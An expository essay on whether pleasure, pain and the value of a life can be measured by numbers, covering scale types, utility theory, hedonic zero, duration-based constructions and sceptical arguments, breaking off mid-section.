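# Can utility numbers represent the value of a life? Measuring pleasure and pain, and the argument from large integers

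## What it means to give a feeling or a life a number

Philosophers and economists often try to measure how good a life is by giving positive numbers to its pleasures and negative numbers to its pains, then adding them up. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, gave this practice its best-known form. Caldini notes in *On the notion of measurable utility* (2020) that Bentham's innovation was to treat pleasure as a measurable quantity, so that lawmakers could apply the doctrine of the greatest happiness directly to taxes and legislation.

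People still disagree about whether such totals mean anything. On one view, pleasure and pain have real amounts, much as rods have lengths. On another, people can only rank feelings. A further view is that some suffering is so bad that no amount of pleasure makes up for it.

Suppose someone assigns −5 to an hour of toothache, +20 to an evening at a concert, and −2 to a year of chronic illness, counting both its good and bad days. These numbers seem to imply that the concert makes up for the toothache with 15 to spare, that it would exactly make up for four such toothaches, and that the ill person would have been slightly better off without the year. Whether any of this follows depends on what the numbers stand for, which we can't tell from the numbers alone.

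### What different scales permit

Numbers represent things when relations among the numbers correspond to relations among the things. In the easy case of length, a larger number corresponds to a longer rod, and addition corresponds to laying rods end to end. But some relations among numbers may correspond to nothing in the things measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example of temperature. Although 60 is twice 30, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

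*Measurement theory and engineering* separates two tasks for anyone who proposes a measure. The first is to justify using numbers at all, by showing that the phenomena and the numbers share a structure. The second is to determine the type of scale, which depends on how much freedom is left in choosing the numbers.

The usual classification of scales arose from a dispute about whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question, and its 19 members still disagreed when they filed their final report in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, suggested that they were arguing about the meaning of "measurement", and that it would be more useful to ask how a set of numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose. Apart from numbers used only as labels, like those on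 football shirts, his answer gives three types of scale.

| Scale | Changes that leave the meaning intact | Comparisons that survive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Which is more | Hardness of minerals; a ranking |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Which difference is larger | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | How many times as much | Length; duration |

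Temperature illustrates the difference between the last two rows. When a Celsius thermometer reads 10, 20 and 30, a Fahrenheit thermometer reads 50, 68 and 86. The two steps are equal on both scales, so "it warmed up as much in the afternoon as in the morning" is true on either. But "twice as hot" depends on the scale, because 30 and 60 degrees Celsius are 86 and 140 degrees Fahrenheit, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio is meaningful on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, and there it is about 1.1. Ratios of length are the same in any unit, so a 20-inch rod is twice as long as a 10-inch rod in centimetres too.

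The same reasoning applies to feelings if we add a pleasant walk at +8 to the list. Suppose first that −5, +8 and +20 only rank the toothache, the walk and the concert. Then −5, +8 and +30 rank them equally well. On the original numbers, the average experience scores 7.5 on a day with a toothache and a concert and 8 on a day with two walks, so the day of walks scores higher. On the new numbers, the averages are 12.5 and 8, so the mixed day scores higher, though the feelings haven't changed.

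Psychologists routinely average ordinal scores, and Stevens did not want to outlaw this, since it often leads to fruitful results. But he pointed out that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. On a questionnaire that runs from 1 to 7, for example, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is as big as the step from 6 to 7.

If the numbers form an interval scale, we can meaningfully compare averages, but not totals over different numbers of experiences. Suppose a concert scores 20 and two walks total 16. Adding 10 to every score, which an interval scale permits, gives the concert 30 and the walks 36, so the ranking reverses. The same shift moves the toothache from −5 to +5 and the year of illness from −2 to +8, so a year that seemed to make a life worse now makes it better. Comparing such totals, or asking whether a life gains by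 being longer, therefore requires a fixed zero. For feelings, the candidate is the hedonic zero, the point at which an experience feels neither good nor bad.

When a scale has a real zero, only the unit is arbitrary. Doubling every score gives 40 against 32, and the concert stays ahead. But a sum of values on a ratio scale may not measure anything. Kelvin is a ratio scale, yet two kettles at 350 kelvin do not make anything that is at 700 kelvin. Adding the lengths of two rods is meaningful because the sum is their length when laid end to end. Anyone who adds up the moments of a life has to say what operation corresponds to the addition.

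Adding happiness and suffering across people requires still more. Knutsson (2016), a philosopher who doubts that they have the necessary structure, says that a claim about a whole population would need a single additive ratio scale that measures both happiness and suffering for everyone. Suppose Ann's suffering is twice the size of the happiness of each of Ben, Chloe and Diana. The sum is then −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Doubling every number to get −4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 2 is equally valid, because the ratios are the same and the total is still positive. But if the unit for suffering could change independently, −4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = −1 would also be valid, and the total would be negative.

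### Representation theorems

To show that feelings, or anything else, support an interval scale, measurement theorists would use a representation theorem. It proves that if a set of comparisons meets certain conditions, all stated without numbers, then a numerical scale of a given type exists that mirrors those comparisons. A companion result establishes how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers.

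Caldini works through a case that bears on pleasure. Imagine a person who can rank alternatives and can also rank swaps: getting *x* in place of *y* adds at least as much as getting *z* in place of *w*. Both rankings must be complete and transitive (every pair is comparable, and the comparisons never run in a circle), and they must agree with each other. There is also a "crossover" condition. If having *x* in place of *y* adds exactly as much as having *z* in place of *w*, then having *x* in place of *z* adds exactly as much as having *y* in place of *w*. Given these conditions, and some technical ones that rule out gaps and jumps, there is a function *u* such that the person ranks the first swap at least as high as the second exactly when

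*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) ≥ *u*(*z*) − *u*(*w*).

Any other function that represents the same comparisons has the form *αu* + *β*, with *α* positive. Replacing *u* with such a function leaves the ratios of differences unchanged, because *β* cancels out of every difference and *α* multiplies all differences equally. So *u* is an interval scale.

The theorem doesn't establish whether real people's comparisons meet its conditions. Caldini concludes that nobody can currently say whether anyone can observe and reproduce a ranking of differences in utility. He compares this with the history of temperature, which began as an ordering of warmer and colder. Thermometers later gave it an interval scale, and thermodynamics supplied the absolute zero. The comparison is encouraging for those who believe that pleasure comes in amounts, but it assumes that there is a quantity to measure, which sceptics deny.

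### Feeling, preference and reward

So far, "the number" has represented how something feels. Discussions of the value of a life can easily confuse this with two other quantities, partly because "utility" has been used for more than one of them. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes experienced utility, the hedonic quality Bentham meant, from decision utility, the weight of an outcome in a decision.

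A *hedonic state* is how good or bad an experience feels at a given moment to the one having it. *Hedonic value* is the value an experience has because of how it feels. *Decision utility* is a number that represents an agent's preferences among options and risks, regardless of what the agent feels. A *reward number* is a number that a machine or brain uses to guide learning or choice.

A single toothache can involve all three quantities: it hurts, the sufferer would pay money or run a small risk to be rid of it, and something in her brain may register a bad result and steer her away from iced drinks. The three might not get the same number, or even numbers on the same type of scale.

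Decision utility has the best-developed mathematics. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why it has to be more than a ranking. A walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. She assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella scores 5, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities were 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would score 4.4 and taking it would score 4, so she should leave it.

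Stretching and shifting the numbers never changes which choice is best. If we double the original utilities and subtract 10, the three outcomes become 10, 0 and −10. Taking the umbrella now scores 0 and leaving it scores −2, so she should still take it. Getting wet has gone from 0 to −10 though her preferences haven't changed, so we can't tell from the minus sign whether getting wet feels bad.

The reason lies in how theorists construct these numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the central representation theorem in the 1940s. It requires an agent's preferences among gambles to be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy independence, meaning that mixing two options with the same third gamble, at the same odds, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Finally, they must satisfy continuity, meaning that for any outcome ranked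 between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as attractive as the middle outcome for certain.

Continuity produces the numbers. Suppose a person is indifferent between a walk for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of the toothache. Then the walk lies 70% of the way up from the toothache to the concert. If the toothache is 0 and the concert is 1, the walk is 0.7. If the toothache is −5 and the concert is +20, the walk is 12.5. If they are 50 and 100, the walk is 85, and all three outcomes have positive values. Each set of numbers represents the same choices. Choices among gambles show how one difference compares with another, but they don't identify a point where good turns into bad, so decision utility has no natural zero.

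Utility numbers need not measure feeling either. A person can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or prefer dying to letting her child die, and neither preference has to reflect how much pleasure she expects. The 70% in the example might partly reflect a dislike of risk. Kahneman and colleagues also report that people make systematic errors when they evaluate past episodes, which can lead them to prefer a plainly worse option. Comparing Alice's numbers with Bob's is harder still, because each set comes from one person's preferences and no one's preferences link the two.

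In reinforcement learning, a common way of training computer programs, a program receives a numerical score, called a reward, after it acts and adjusts itself to score higher. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An engineer can look up the reward, whereas an observer has to infer decision utility from an agent's choices, and it need not be stored anywhere inside the agent. The definition of reward leaves open whether the number ever measures how anything feels.

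### The points in dispute

The *Archimedean assumption* is that enough of a smaller good or bad always outweighs a larger one. For example, if a walk is worth anything at all, some number of walks is worth more than a concert. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) describe agents who would reject this assumption because there is something they would not trade for any amount of something else. They prove that such preferences can still have numerical utilities if the utilities are surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small numbers.

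*Wireheading* means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the system that registers it, without the events that normally cause it. The name suggests a wire run into the brain. A program would do the equivalent by overwriting its own score.

*Hedonium* is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and nothing else. The EA Forum page *Hedonium* credits the term to a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman. LessWrong, a discussion site, describes it as a uniform substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of bliss, and notes that people disagree about whether a universe full of it would be good.

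With these terms the dispute breaks up into questions that can have separate answers:

- **Do feelings have amounts?** If people can only rank their feelings, −5 and +20 are place-markers and their sum means nothing. If feelings have amounts, one still has to say what fixes the zero and the unit.
- **Could the amount be a stored number?** Someone who thinks that a blissful mind matters for the quantity of pleasure in it may have to explain why a computer that stores a very large integer does not matter as much, which is the challenge of the large-integer argument.
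- **Do equal plus and minus cancel?** Five units of pleasure and five of pain sum to zero on paper. That presupposes a common unit for the two, and even with one, a person might deny that a life containing both is worth the same as a life containing neither.

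## The view that pleasure and pain have measurable amounts

Bentham held that the amount of pleasure in an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, put his idea in modern terms by assigning a hedonic value to an episode, meaning a stretch of experience with a beginning and an end. An episode has some intensity at each moment, positive for pleasure and negative for pain, and its hedonic value is the sum of those intensities over time (strictly, the integral). Ten minutes at a steady intensity of 3 have a value of 30. If the intensity then drops to 1 for another five minutes, the whole episode has a value of 35.

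Bentham also proposed a test for when two feelings are equal in amount. Two pains are equal if a person has no preference about which one to escape, and a pleasure and a pain are equal if she has no preference between having both and having neither. Pains therefore go on the same scale as pleasures, as negative amounts.

This scheme implies that order doesn't matter, which looks wrong, since most diners would rather have dessert after the main course. Benthamites reply that changing the order of the courses changes how much pleasure each one gives. The scheme adds up the feelings, so the total reflects this change.

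All of this assumes that intensities are numbers we can add. In 1871 an anonymous reviewer of the economist William Stanley Jevons complained that nobody had shown this. The reviewer wrote that to do mathematics with pleasure, we must be able to say that the pleasure of eating a beefsteak is to that of drinking a glass of beer "as five to four", and that those words "convey no particular meaning to us". People who think that pleasure has real amounts have to explain what such a ratio means.

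### Sidgwick and the hedonic zero

The Victorian utilitarian Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that anyone who aims at the greatest happiness assumes that pleasures and pains stand in definite quantitative relations, since otherwise they couldn't be parts of a total. He thought ordinary prudence assumes this too, and that it takes all pleasures and pains to bear finite ratios to one another. On this view, a weaker pleasure would balance a more intense one if it lasted long enough.

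This is the Archimedean assumption applied to feelings. Sidgwick didn't consider it strictly necessary. If the smallest amount of some superior pleasure outweighed any amount of an ordinary one, calculations involving the superior pleasure would be simpler, because we could ignore the ordinary one.

Ratios require a zero, and the need for one is even clearer when we subtract pains from pleasures. If pain is a negative quantity of pleasure, there must be a point where one turns into the other, which Sidgwick called the hedonistic zero. We continually pass from pleasure to pain and back, so unless every change is abrupt, we must be at zero at least momentarily, though Sidgwick didn't claim that anyone stays there for long. He also denied that zero is our normal condition, because he thought a healthy person free of irksome work often gets mild pleasure from the ordinary business of living.

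Kahneman and colleagues support the idea of a neutral point with a demonstration. Someone puts each hand in a different pail of warm water, one warmer than the other. Eventually both hands feel neither hot nor cold, even though the water temperatures still differ. The researchers think hedonic neutrality is also distinctive enough to be used to match experiences across time and even between people. This is an argument by analogy, because the demonstration only concerns temperature.

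Defenders of measurement disagree about which states are at zero. Some philosophers put dreamless sleep and death there. Klocksiem (2009), in *On the Measurability of Pleasure and Pain*, objects that a dreamless sleeper isn't on the scale. He thinks pleasure, like belief, is an attitude towards something. Someone in dreamless sleep has no view about any proposition, which is different from thinking each one is 50% likely. His example of a real zero is thinking about the Philadelphia Athletics winning the 1911 World Series and not caring. The distinction doesn't affect totals, since the hour contributes nothing either way. It does affect averages, because an hour at zero lowers the average of a pleasant day, while an hour off the scale is left out.

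Sidgwick acknowledged that experience can't verify the assumption that each pleasure has a definite degree, because a pleasure exists only while someone feels it and we mostly compare pleasures in imagination. He thought that nothing in experience contradicts the assumption, either. Even if the degrees are real, our moods bias us towards some pleasures and against others. Exact knowledge of where each feeling belongs on the scale is at best an ideal, and we can never tell how close to it we are. He advised making the comparison many times, in different moods, and averaging the results, while expecting only a rough approximation.

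### Counting noticeable steps

One way to give the numbers a meaning is to count units of pleasure. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that the unit is the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice. Skyrms and Narens think Bentham had something similar in mind, because he talked of counting particles of pleasure.

The first unit of pleasure is the smallest improvement on a feeling at the hedonic zero that a person can notice. Each further improvement that she can just notice from the new level adds another unit. If a walk is 8 units above zero and a concert is 20, the concert is two and a half times as intense. Pains are counted downwards from zero in the same way. The value of an episode is the number of units multiplied by the time spent at that level.

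If this works, it gives us more than a ratio scale. The numbers are counts, so nobody is free to double them, and we can add Ann's 8 steps to Ben's 5. That is why the economist Yew-Kwang Ng later took up the method as a way to compare happiness between people. It requires the following assumptions:

- There is a smallest difference that each person can notice.
- The number of steps between two feelings doesn't depend on the route from one to the other.
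- Every step is worth the same, whether it is the first or the twentieth, and whether it is Ann's or Ben's.
- There is a hedonic zero to count from.

This method relies mainly on the assumption that all just noticeable steps in pleasure are equal, which Edgeworth took as an axiom. If a wine taster can distinguish 40 grades of pleasure in wine and a casual drinker can distinguish 10, the method implies that the best wine gives her four times as much pleasure as it gives him. She may enjoy it that much more, or she may just be better at telling her feelings apart, and we can't determine which by counting steps. Sceptics add that "not noticeably different" isn't transitive.

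### Trading intensity against duration

The other construction uses time, which we already know how to measure. Suppose that ten minutes of feeling A are exactly as good as thirty minutes of feeling B, and let *a* and *b* be their intensities. If value is intensity multiplied by duration, then 10*a* = 30*b*, so A is three times as intense as B. If we set B's intensity at 1, A's is 3.

Doubling both intensities preserves the equality, because 10 × 6 = 30 × 2. But if we add 1 to each, A becomes 4 and B becomes 2, and ten minutes of A (40) no longer equal thirty minutes of B (60). So we can choose the unit but not the zero, which makes this a ratio scale.

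It also tells us what addition stands for: having one episode after another, like laying rods end to end.

Skyrms and Narens explain where the zero comes from by comparing episodes to gambles. If every episode lasts exactly an hour, one with forty minutes of feeling A and twenty of feeling B resembles a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then applies, with shares of time in place of probabilities, but it gives only an interval scale. Letting the length vary supplies the zero. An episode that lasts no time must be worth nothing, whatever its intensity, so a feeling is at zero if spending some time in it is exactly as good as spending no time in it. Gambles have no counterpart to this, because their probabilities always add up to one.

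Pains go on the same scale. If five minutes of pain C together with twenty minutes of B are exactly as good as nothing, then 5*c* + 20 = 0, so *c*, the intensity of C, is −4.

Kahneman and colleagues' version assumes less. Someone turns a dial to record how she feels from moment to moment. The readings only need to be in the right order and mark the neutral point, so a 6 need not be one and a half times as intense as a 4. But if ten minutes at 6 are exactly as good as thirty minutes at 4, then a minute at 6 is worth three times as much as a minute at 4. Their theorem generalises this. Given certain axioms, there is a function *v*, with *v*(0) = 0, that converts readings into values, so that one episode is at least as good as another exactly when its total of *v* over time is at least as large. Only the unit of *v* is arbitrary.

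The construction needs these assumptions:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its value.
- Making a moment better never makes the whole worse.
- If one stretch of experience is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after it (separability).
- An hour at a given intensity counts the same whenever it happens (time neutrality).
- The same reading on the dial means the same feeling throughout. Kahneman and colleagues accept that this probably fails if we compare someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult.
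- Any two episodes are comparable, small changes in intensity never make value jump, and enough of a weaker feeling always balances a stronger one. Skyrms and Narens concede that all three are psychologically questionable.

One objection to separability is that whether you would get more out of a strenuous walk or a book this afternoon depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that this is a fact about activities, and they see no reason for the morning to matter again if the dial already registers your tiredness. Klocksiem similarly answers the complaint that a six-hour baseball game isn't twice as much fun as a three-hour one by pointing out that spectators get bored, so the intensity of their pleasure falls. If the intensity stayed constant, it would be hard to deny that the longer game gave twice the pleasure.

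I think these replies succeed, but at a cost.

The separability axiom is now hard to test, because any apparent violation can count as a change in intensity. Mitrouchev's *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (2023) finds philosophical problems with separability and time neutrality.

People who look back on an episode largely ignore how long it lasted, so memory is a poor guide to whether two episodes are "exactly as good". Kahneman and colleagues therefore treat their axioms as rules for evaluating records made at the time, not as a description of how people judge. The person herself could do the evaluating, or an observer who has the whole record.

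They have some evidence that such records are informative. Reports of the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks vary with the stimulus in an orderly way, and the pattern is similar from person to person. In a study of patients undergoing colonoscopies, the physicians' ratings of discomfort correlated with the patients' own at 0.67, which would be hard to explain if the patients' reports were arbitrary. But the correlation would be the same if we doubled every patient's rating or added 3 to it, so it can't establish a zero or a unit.

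### Combining people by multiplying

The duration method fixes a zero for each person but leaves each person's unit arbitrary. Skyrms and Narens conclude that, on this method, adding pleasures across people is meaningless but multiplying them is meaningful. Suppose one plan gives Peter a pleasure of 2 and Paul a pleasure of 8, while another gives them 4 and 5. The first plan has the larger sum, 10 against 9. Since Peter's unit is arbitrary, we can multiply his numbers by ten, and then the second plan has the larger sum, 45 against 28. The second plan has the larger product whichever unit we use for Peter.

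| | First plan | Second plan | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 2 and 8 | 4 and 5 | |
| Sum | 10 | 9 | First |
| Product | 16 | 20 | Second |
| Peter's numbers times ten | 20 and 8 | 40 and 5 | |
| Sum | 28 | 45 | Second |
| Product | 160 | 200 | Second |

The order of the sums reverses although nobody's feelings have changed. The order of the products stays the same because multiplying Peter's numbers by *c* and Paul's by *d* multiplies every plan's product by *cd*. Comparing products therefore amounts to comparing proportional changes. Moving from the first plan to the second doubles Peter's pleasure and reduces Paul's to five-eighths. Since 2 × 5/8 = 1.25, which is more than 1, the second plan has the larger product.

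The choice of rule can matter a great deal. In one of Skyrms and Narens's examples, Adam and Eve divide $100, and each must get at least $1. Adam's pleasure equals the number of dollars he gets, and Eve's equals the square root of hers. Maximising the sum gives Adam $99. But if we multiply Eve's numbers by 100, which is equally legitimate, maximising the sum gives Eve $99. Maximising the product gives Adam two-thirds of the money on either scale.

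Some philosophers also like the product rule because it seems to favour people who have little. Skyrms and Narens point out that talk of equality is meaningless here, since we can't compare Peter's level with Paul's. If we multiply Peter's original numbers by four, the first plan gives 8 and 8, which looks equal, and the second gives 16 and 5. The product rule still favours the second plan, by 80 to 64.

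The rule also works only for a fixed group. Adding a person with a pleasure of 2 doubles the product, but the same pleasure could measure 0.5 in different units, and then adding that person would halve it. So we can't use the product to decide whether adding a happy person makes things better.

Multiplying utilities also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose options A, B and C give Adam utilities of 1, 3 and 5, and give Eve 5, 3 and 1. The products are 5, 9 and 5. If we value a coin toss between A and C by multiplying first and then averaging over the outcomes, the toss is worth 5, so a planner would prefer B, although Adam and Eve each expect 3 either way and are indifferent. If we average first and then multiply, the toss is worth 3 × 3 = 9, although each outcome is worth only 5. This ranking violates the independence condition on rational preference. A theorem by the economist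 John Harsanyi implies that avoiding both problems requires adding utilities instead, which brings back the arbitrary units.

The rule fails when everyone is in pain, because the sign of the product then depends on whether the number of people is even or odd. Pains of −2 and −3 multiply to +6, and adding a third pain of −4 makes the product −24. Skyrms and Narens can repair this by multiplying the sizes of the pains and putting a minus sign in front. But then pains of −2 and −8 score −16, while pains of −4 and −5 score −20, so the rule now seems to favour concentrating pain, even though it seemed to favour spreading pleasure.

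They find no solution for groups in which some people are happy and others are suffering. If we subtract total pain from total pleasure, the result again depends on arbitrary units. They also try dividing total pleasure by one plus total pain. Suppose Eve has a pleasure of 2 and Adam a pain of 1 in one situation, while in another Eve has a pleasure of 1 and Adam feels neither pleasure nor pain. Both situations score 1. If we multiply Adam's numbers by ten, the first situation's score falls to 2/11, and if we divide them by ten, it rises to about 1.8. The second still scores 1 in both cases, so the ranking depends on Adam's unit.

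This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to subtract the world's suffering from its happiness. The duration method supports adding and subtracting within one person, but doing so across people requires a common unit, which the method doesn't provide. Edgeworth's noticeable step would provide one if every step has equal worth. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people already share a scale, but their evidence is mostly the kind of agreement between raters described above.

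### What pleasures have in common

Both constructions assume that pleasantness is a single thing that numbers can measure. Many philosophers doubt this. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, calls their argument the heterogeneity objection. The taste of ice cream, the feeling of being loved and the excitement of a detective story don't seem to share any feeling, and neither do a burn, a nightmare and boredom. If pleasures have no common property, we can't compare them by how much of it they have.

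One response is that pleasures have in common the way we react to them. On this theory, a feeling is pleasant because the person having it wants it to continue. Desires vary in strength, so we can compare pleasures by how strongly people want them. Moen thinks the explanation runs the other way, and that we want pancakes because they taste good. If tasting good were just a matter of our wanting the taste, "I want pancakes because they are pleasant" would explain nothing. People can also enjoy a pleasant surprise before they have had time to form any desire about it.

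As Moen reads him, Bentham held that every pleasant experience has two parts, a particular sensation and a separate quantity of pleasure. The mind would contain something like a thermometer, which measures sunbeams, boiling water and ice cubes on a single scale. Moen objects that this doesn't match experience. When you jam your finger, you feel one thing, a pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation there and a general drop in your mood. And if you eat chocolate while pinching yourself, you can feel pleasure and pain at once, which a single reading couldn't show.

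Moen's own answer is *dimensionalism*, the theory that pleasure and pain are opposite directions of one dimension along which experiences vary. He borrows an analogy with loudness from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's chirp sound nothing alike, and loudness isn't an extra sound that accompanies each of them, but we can still say which is loudest. Similarly, ice cream and a detective story can differ in every other respect and both be pleasant, one more than the other. The theory places the pain of a jammed finger in the finger, because the sensation there is itself unpleasant. It also allows the same taste to become more or less pleasant, as the taste of coffee does for many people between childhood and adulthood.

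If Moen is right, different kinds of pleasure and pain can be compared. But a dimension may support only an ordinal scale, as the hardness of minerals does. Dimensionalism explains how there could be something to measure, but measuring it still requires noticeable steps or duration. The duration method also needs a single intensity for each moment. If someone can enjoy chocolate and suffer a pinch at the same time, the method needs a rule for combining the two, and Moen doesn't provide one.

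Klocksiem answers the objection without dimensionalism. He thinks pleasure is an attitude, so he attributes the variety to its objects. Enjoying a novel and enjoying a massage are the same attitude towards different things, and we compare the enjoyments by intensity and duration. He adds that being unable to say which of two pleasures is greater doesn't show that neither is. Similarly, we often can't say which of two vaguely described objects has more mass.

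### Whether sums of pleasure are meaningless

Some critics accept that we can rank pleasures but deny that adding or subtracting them makes sense. Klocksiem discusses three of their arguments, which he takes from the philosopher John Hall.

The first example concerns toothaches. Five aching teeth hurt more than two, but according to the critic, it makes no sense to ask whether curing one tooth brings more relief to a man with two toothaches or to a man with five. In Klocksiem's version, Adam has two aching teeth and Burt has five, and the dentist leaves each with one aching tooth. Burt started in more pain than Adam and they ended in equal pain, so Burt must have had more relief.

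This is correct, but it is an easier case than the critic's. Burt's relief includes all of Adam's and more, so we can tell from the ranking alone that it is larger. In the same way, a runner who moves up from fifth place to first gains more than one who moves up from second to first, even though places in a race are purely ordinal. Klocksiem's example doesn't settle the hard comparison between going from five aching teeth to four and going from two to one, where neither change includes the other.

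Klocksiem has a better reply to the argument from temperature, which is that temperatures don't add up when we mix two bowls of water, so perhaps pleasures don't add up either. He replies that temperature is a kind of average of heat over a volume of water, and that heat does add up. A second water heater in a basement doubles the amount of hot water but not the temperature of the room. He thinks that the total pleasure in an episode is like the heat, because we get it by multiplying intensity by duration. The analogy shows that a quantity can add up even when a related one doesn't, but it can't show that pleasure is such a quantity, since multiplying intensity by duration already assumes that intensity has a ratio scale.

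The remaining argument is against subtracting pain from pleasure. If a door is five feet in front of you and a filing cabinet is three feet behind you, there is no "door and cabinet" two feet in front of you. Similarly, the argument goes, if you enjoy your coffee to degree 5 and dislike the weather to degree 3, there is no reason to think that you are at +2. Klocksiem answers that the claim is only that both feelings affect how enjoyable the moment is overall, which doesn't require a combined object, coffee-and-weather, that you enjoy to degree 2.

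He also distinguishes gross pleasure from net pleasure, which is gross pleasure minus pain. Five minutes of enjoying coffee to degree 1 gives 5 units of pleasure, both gross and net. Seven minutes of the same enjoyment plus one minute of a burnt tongue at degree −2 gives 7 units gross but still 5 net. A critic who says that adding pain doesn't remove any pleasure is right about the gross amount, but Bentham's calculus uses the net amount.

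Klocksiem bases his positive case on trade-offs, developing an argument from the philosopher Hastings Rashdall. Rashdall held that if I don't care whether I get one minute of one pleasure or two minutes of another, I may reasonably call the first twice as intense. Denying that duration and intensity both contribute to the amount of pleasure has odd results, for example that ten minutes of a pleasure contain no more of it than five minutes at the same intensity.

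But he admits that precise trade-offs are difficult. He enjoyed the final out of a rare no-hitter in baseball much more than a good catch earlier in the game, but he can't say how much longer his enjoyment of the catch would have had to last to make up the difference. He compares this to weighing things on a balance, where friction limits our precision but we don't conclude that mass itself is imprecise. The analogy is limited because we have many independent ways to measure mass that agree closely, while defenders of measurable intensity rely mainly on people's comparisons of their own feelings.

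Klocksiem tentatively concludes that pleasure and pain can be measured on a ratio scale. *The Amenability of Pleasure and Pain to Aggregation* (2010), a later article that rebuts the same three arguments, defends interval measurement. An interval scale would let us compare the relief two patients get from a dentist, but not the total pleasure or pain in a short episode and a long one.

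## The view that feelings can be ranked but not measured

Even an interval scale requires that one difference in feeling can equal another. Sceptics agree that a burn hurts more than a pinprick, but they don't think there is any fact about how much more. In *Why the Intrinsic Value of Hedonic Sensations Is Not Quantifiable*, the philosopher Ingmar Persson (2019) accepts that we can measure how long a pain lasts, because we can place it, at least roughly, in the same stretch of time as its cause. He argues that we can't place its intensity on the scale of its cause in the same way. A hotplate may be at 48 degrees, but that number doesn't measure the intensity of the pain it produces. If Persson is right, Bentham's formula multiplies a duration in minutes by an intensity that has no numerical value.

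### Pains that feel the same

In *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of “Better/Worse than”*, Persson (2014) argues from cases where feelings are too close to tell apart. The argument starts from the idea that how much something hurts depends on other facts, such as what is happening in the skin and nerves. Two pains can't differ unless these underlying facts differ, but the facts can differ slightly while the pains feel the same.

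Suppose a hotplate produces three stimuli, A, B and C, whose power to cause pain is 50, 51 and 52 units. The person touching it feels a difference between two stimuli only if they are at least two units apart.

1. A and B are one unit apart, so they feel the same.
2. B and C are one unit apart, so they feel the same.
3. A and C are two units apart, so C hurts more than A.

Assigning numbers to these pains leads to a contradiction. If A gets 7, B must also get 7 because it feels the same as A, and C must get 7 because it feels the same as B. But C hurts more than A, so it needs a higher number. The contradiction arises because feeling the same, unlike equality between numbers, apparently isn't transitive.

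This would also be a problem for rankings, because an ordinal scale gives equal numbers to ties too and so can't represent A, B and C. Persson accepts that "better than" isn't transitive, and Rachels (1998) holds the same about "hedonically better than" in *Hedonic Value*. Anyone who wants to give up amounts of pain but keep an ordinary ranking therefore has to find a flaw in the argument or limit its scope.

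The philosopher Larry Temkin also doubts that "better than" is always transitive, but he doesn't think Persson has shown why. In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) points out that if the value of an experience depends only on what it is like, that value stays the same whatever we compare the experience with. So if experiences A and C have different values, B's value can't equal both.

Persson's illustration has this difficulty. He suggests that some differences between stimuli may be too small for the nervous system to pass on to the brain. But if A and B send the brain the same signal, and B and C do too, then A and C also send the same signal. The person then couldn't tell A from C, though in the example she can. At least one of the small differences must therefore reach her brain, even though she doesn't notice it when she compares neighbouring pains.

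Temkin guesses that Persson may be imagining three different values, with each neighbouring pair too close to distinguish. Temkin thinks this would explain the argument's appeal without showing that it is correct. The utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whose view Knutsson discusses, believes that such small differences are real and proposes a way to detect them. Suppose a person notices that pain C is worse than pain A, but not that it is worse than pain B. Tännsjö argues that if B were exactly as painful as A, she would notice both, so B must be slightly worse than A. By similar reasoning, B must be slightly better than C. Tännsjö thinks these differences matter morally, although nobody notices them directly.

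Hidden differences can explain Persson's pattern only if one pain can be slightly worse than another without the sufferer being able to tell. She might fail to tell even if she felt each pain fully, because comparing two pains usually means remembering one while feeling the other. This makes the idea less odd, even if a pain is nothing more than how it feels. The explanation requires only that our comparisons are imperfect, which seems much easier to believe than that B's painfulness equals two different amounts.

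### Using mistakes to build a scale

If comparisons are imperfect, people's mistakes may be informative. Suppose the person experiences each pair of stimuli a hundred times, in random order, and must say each time which hurt more. She picks B over A 60 times, C over B 60 times, and C over A 69 times.

An experimenter who says that two pains "feel the same" whenever the split is closer than 65 to 35 will find Persson's pattern, in which A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. But the cutoff produces this pattern, and the percentages themselves fit a scale quite well.

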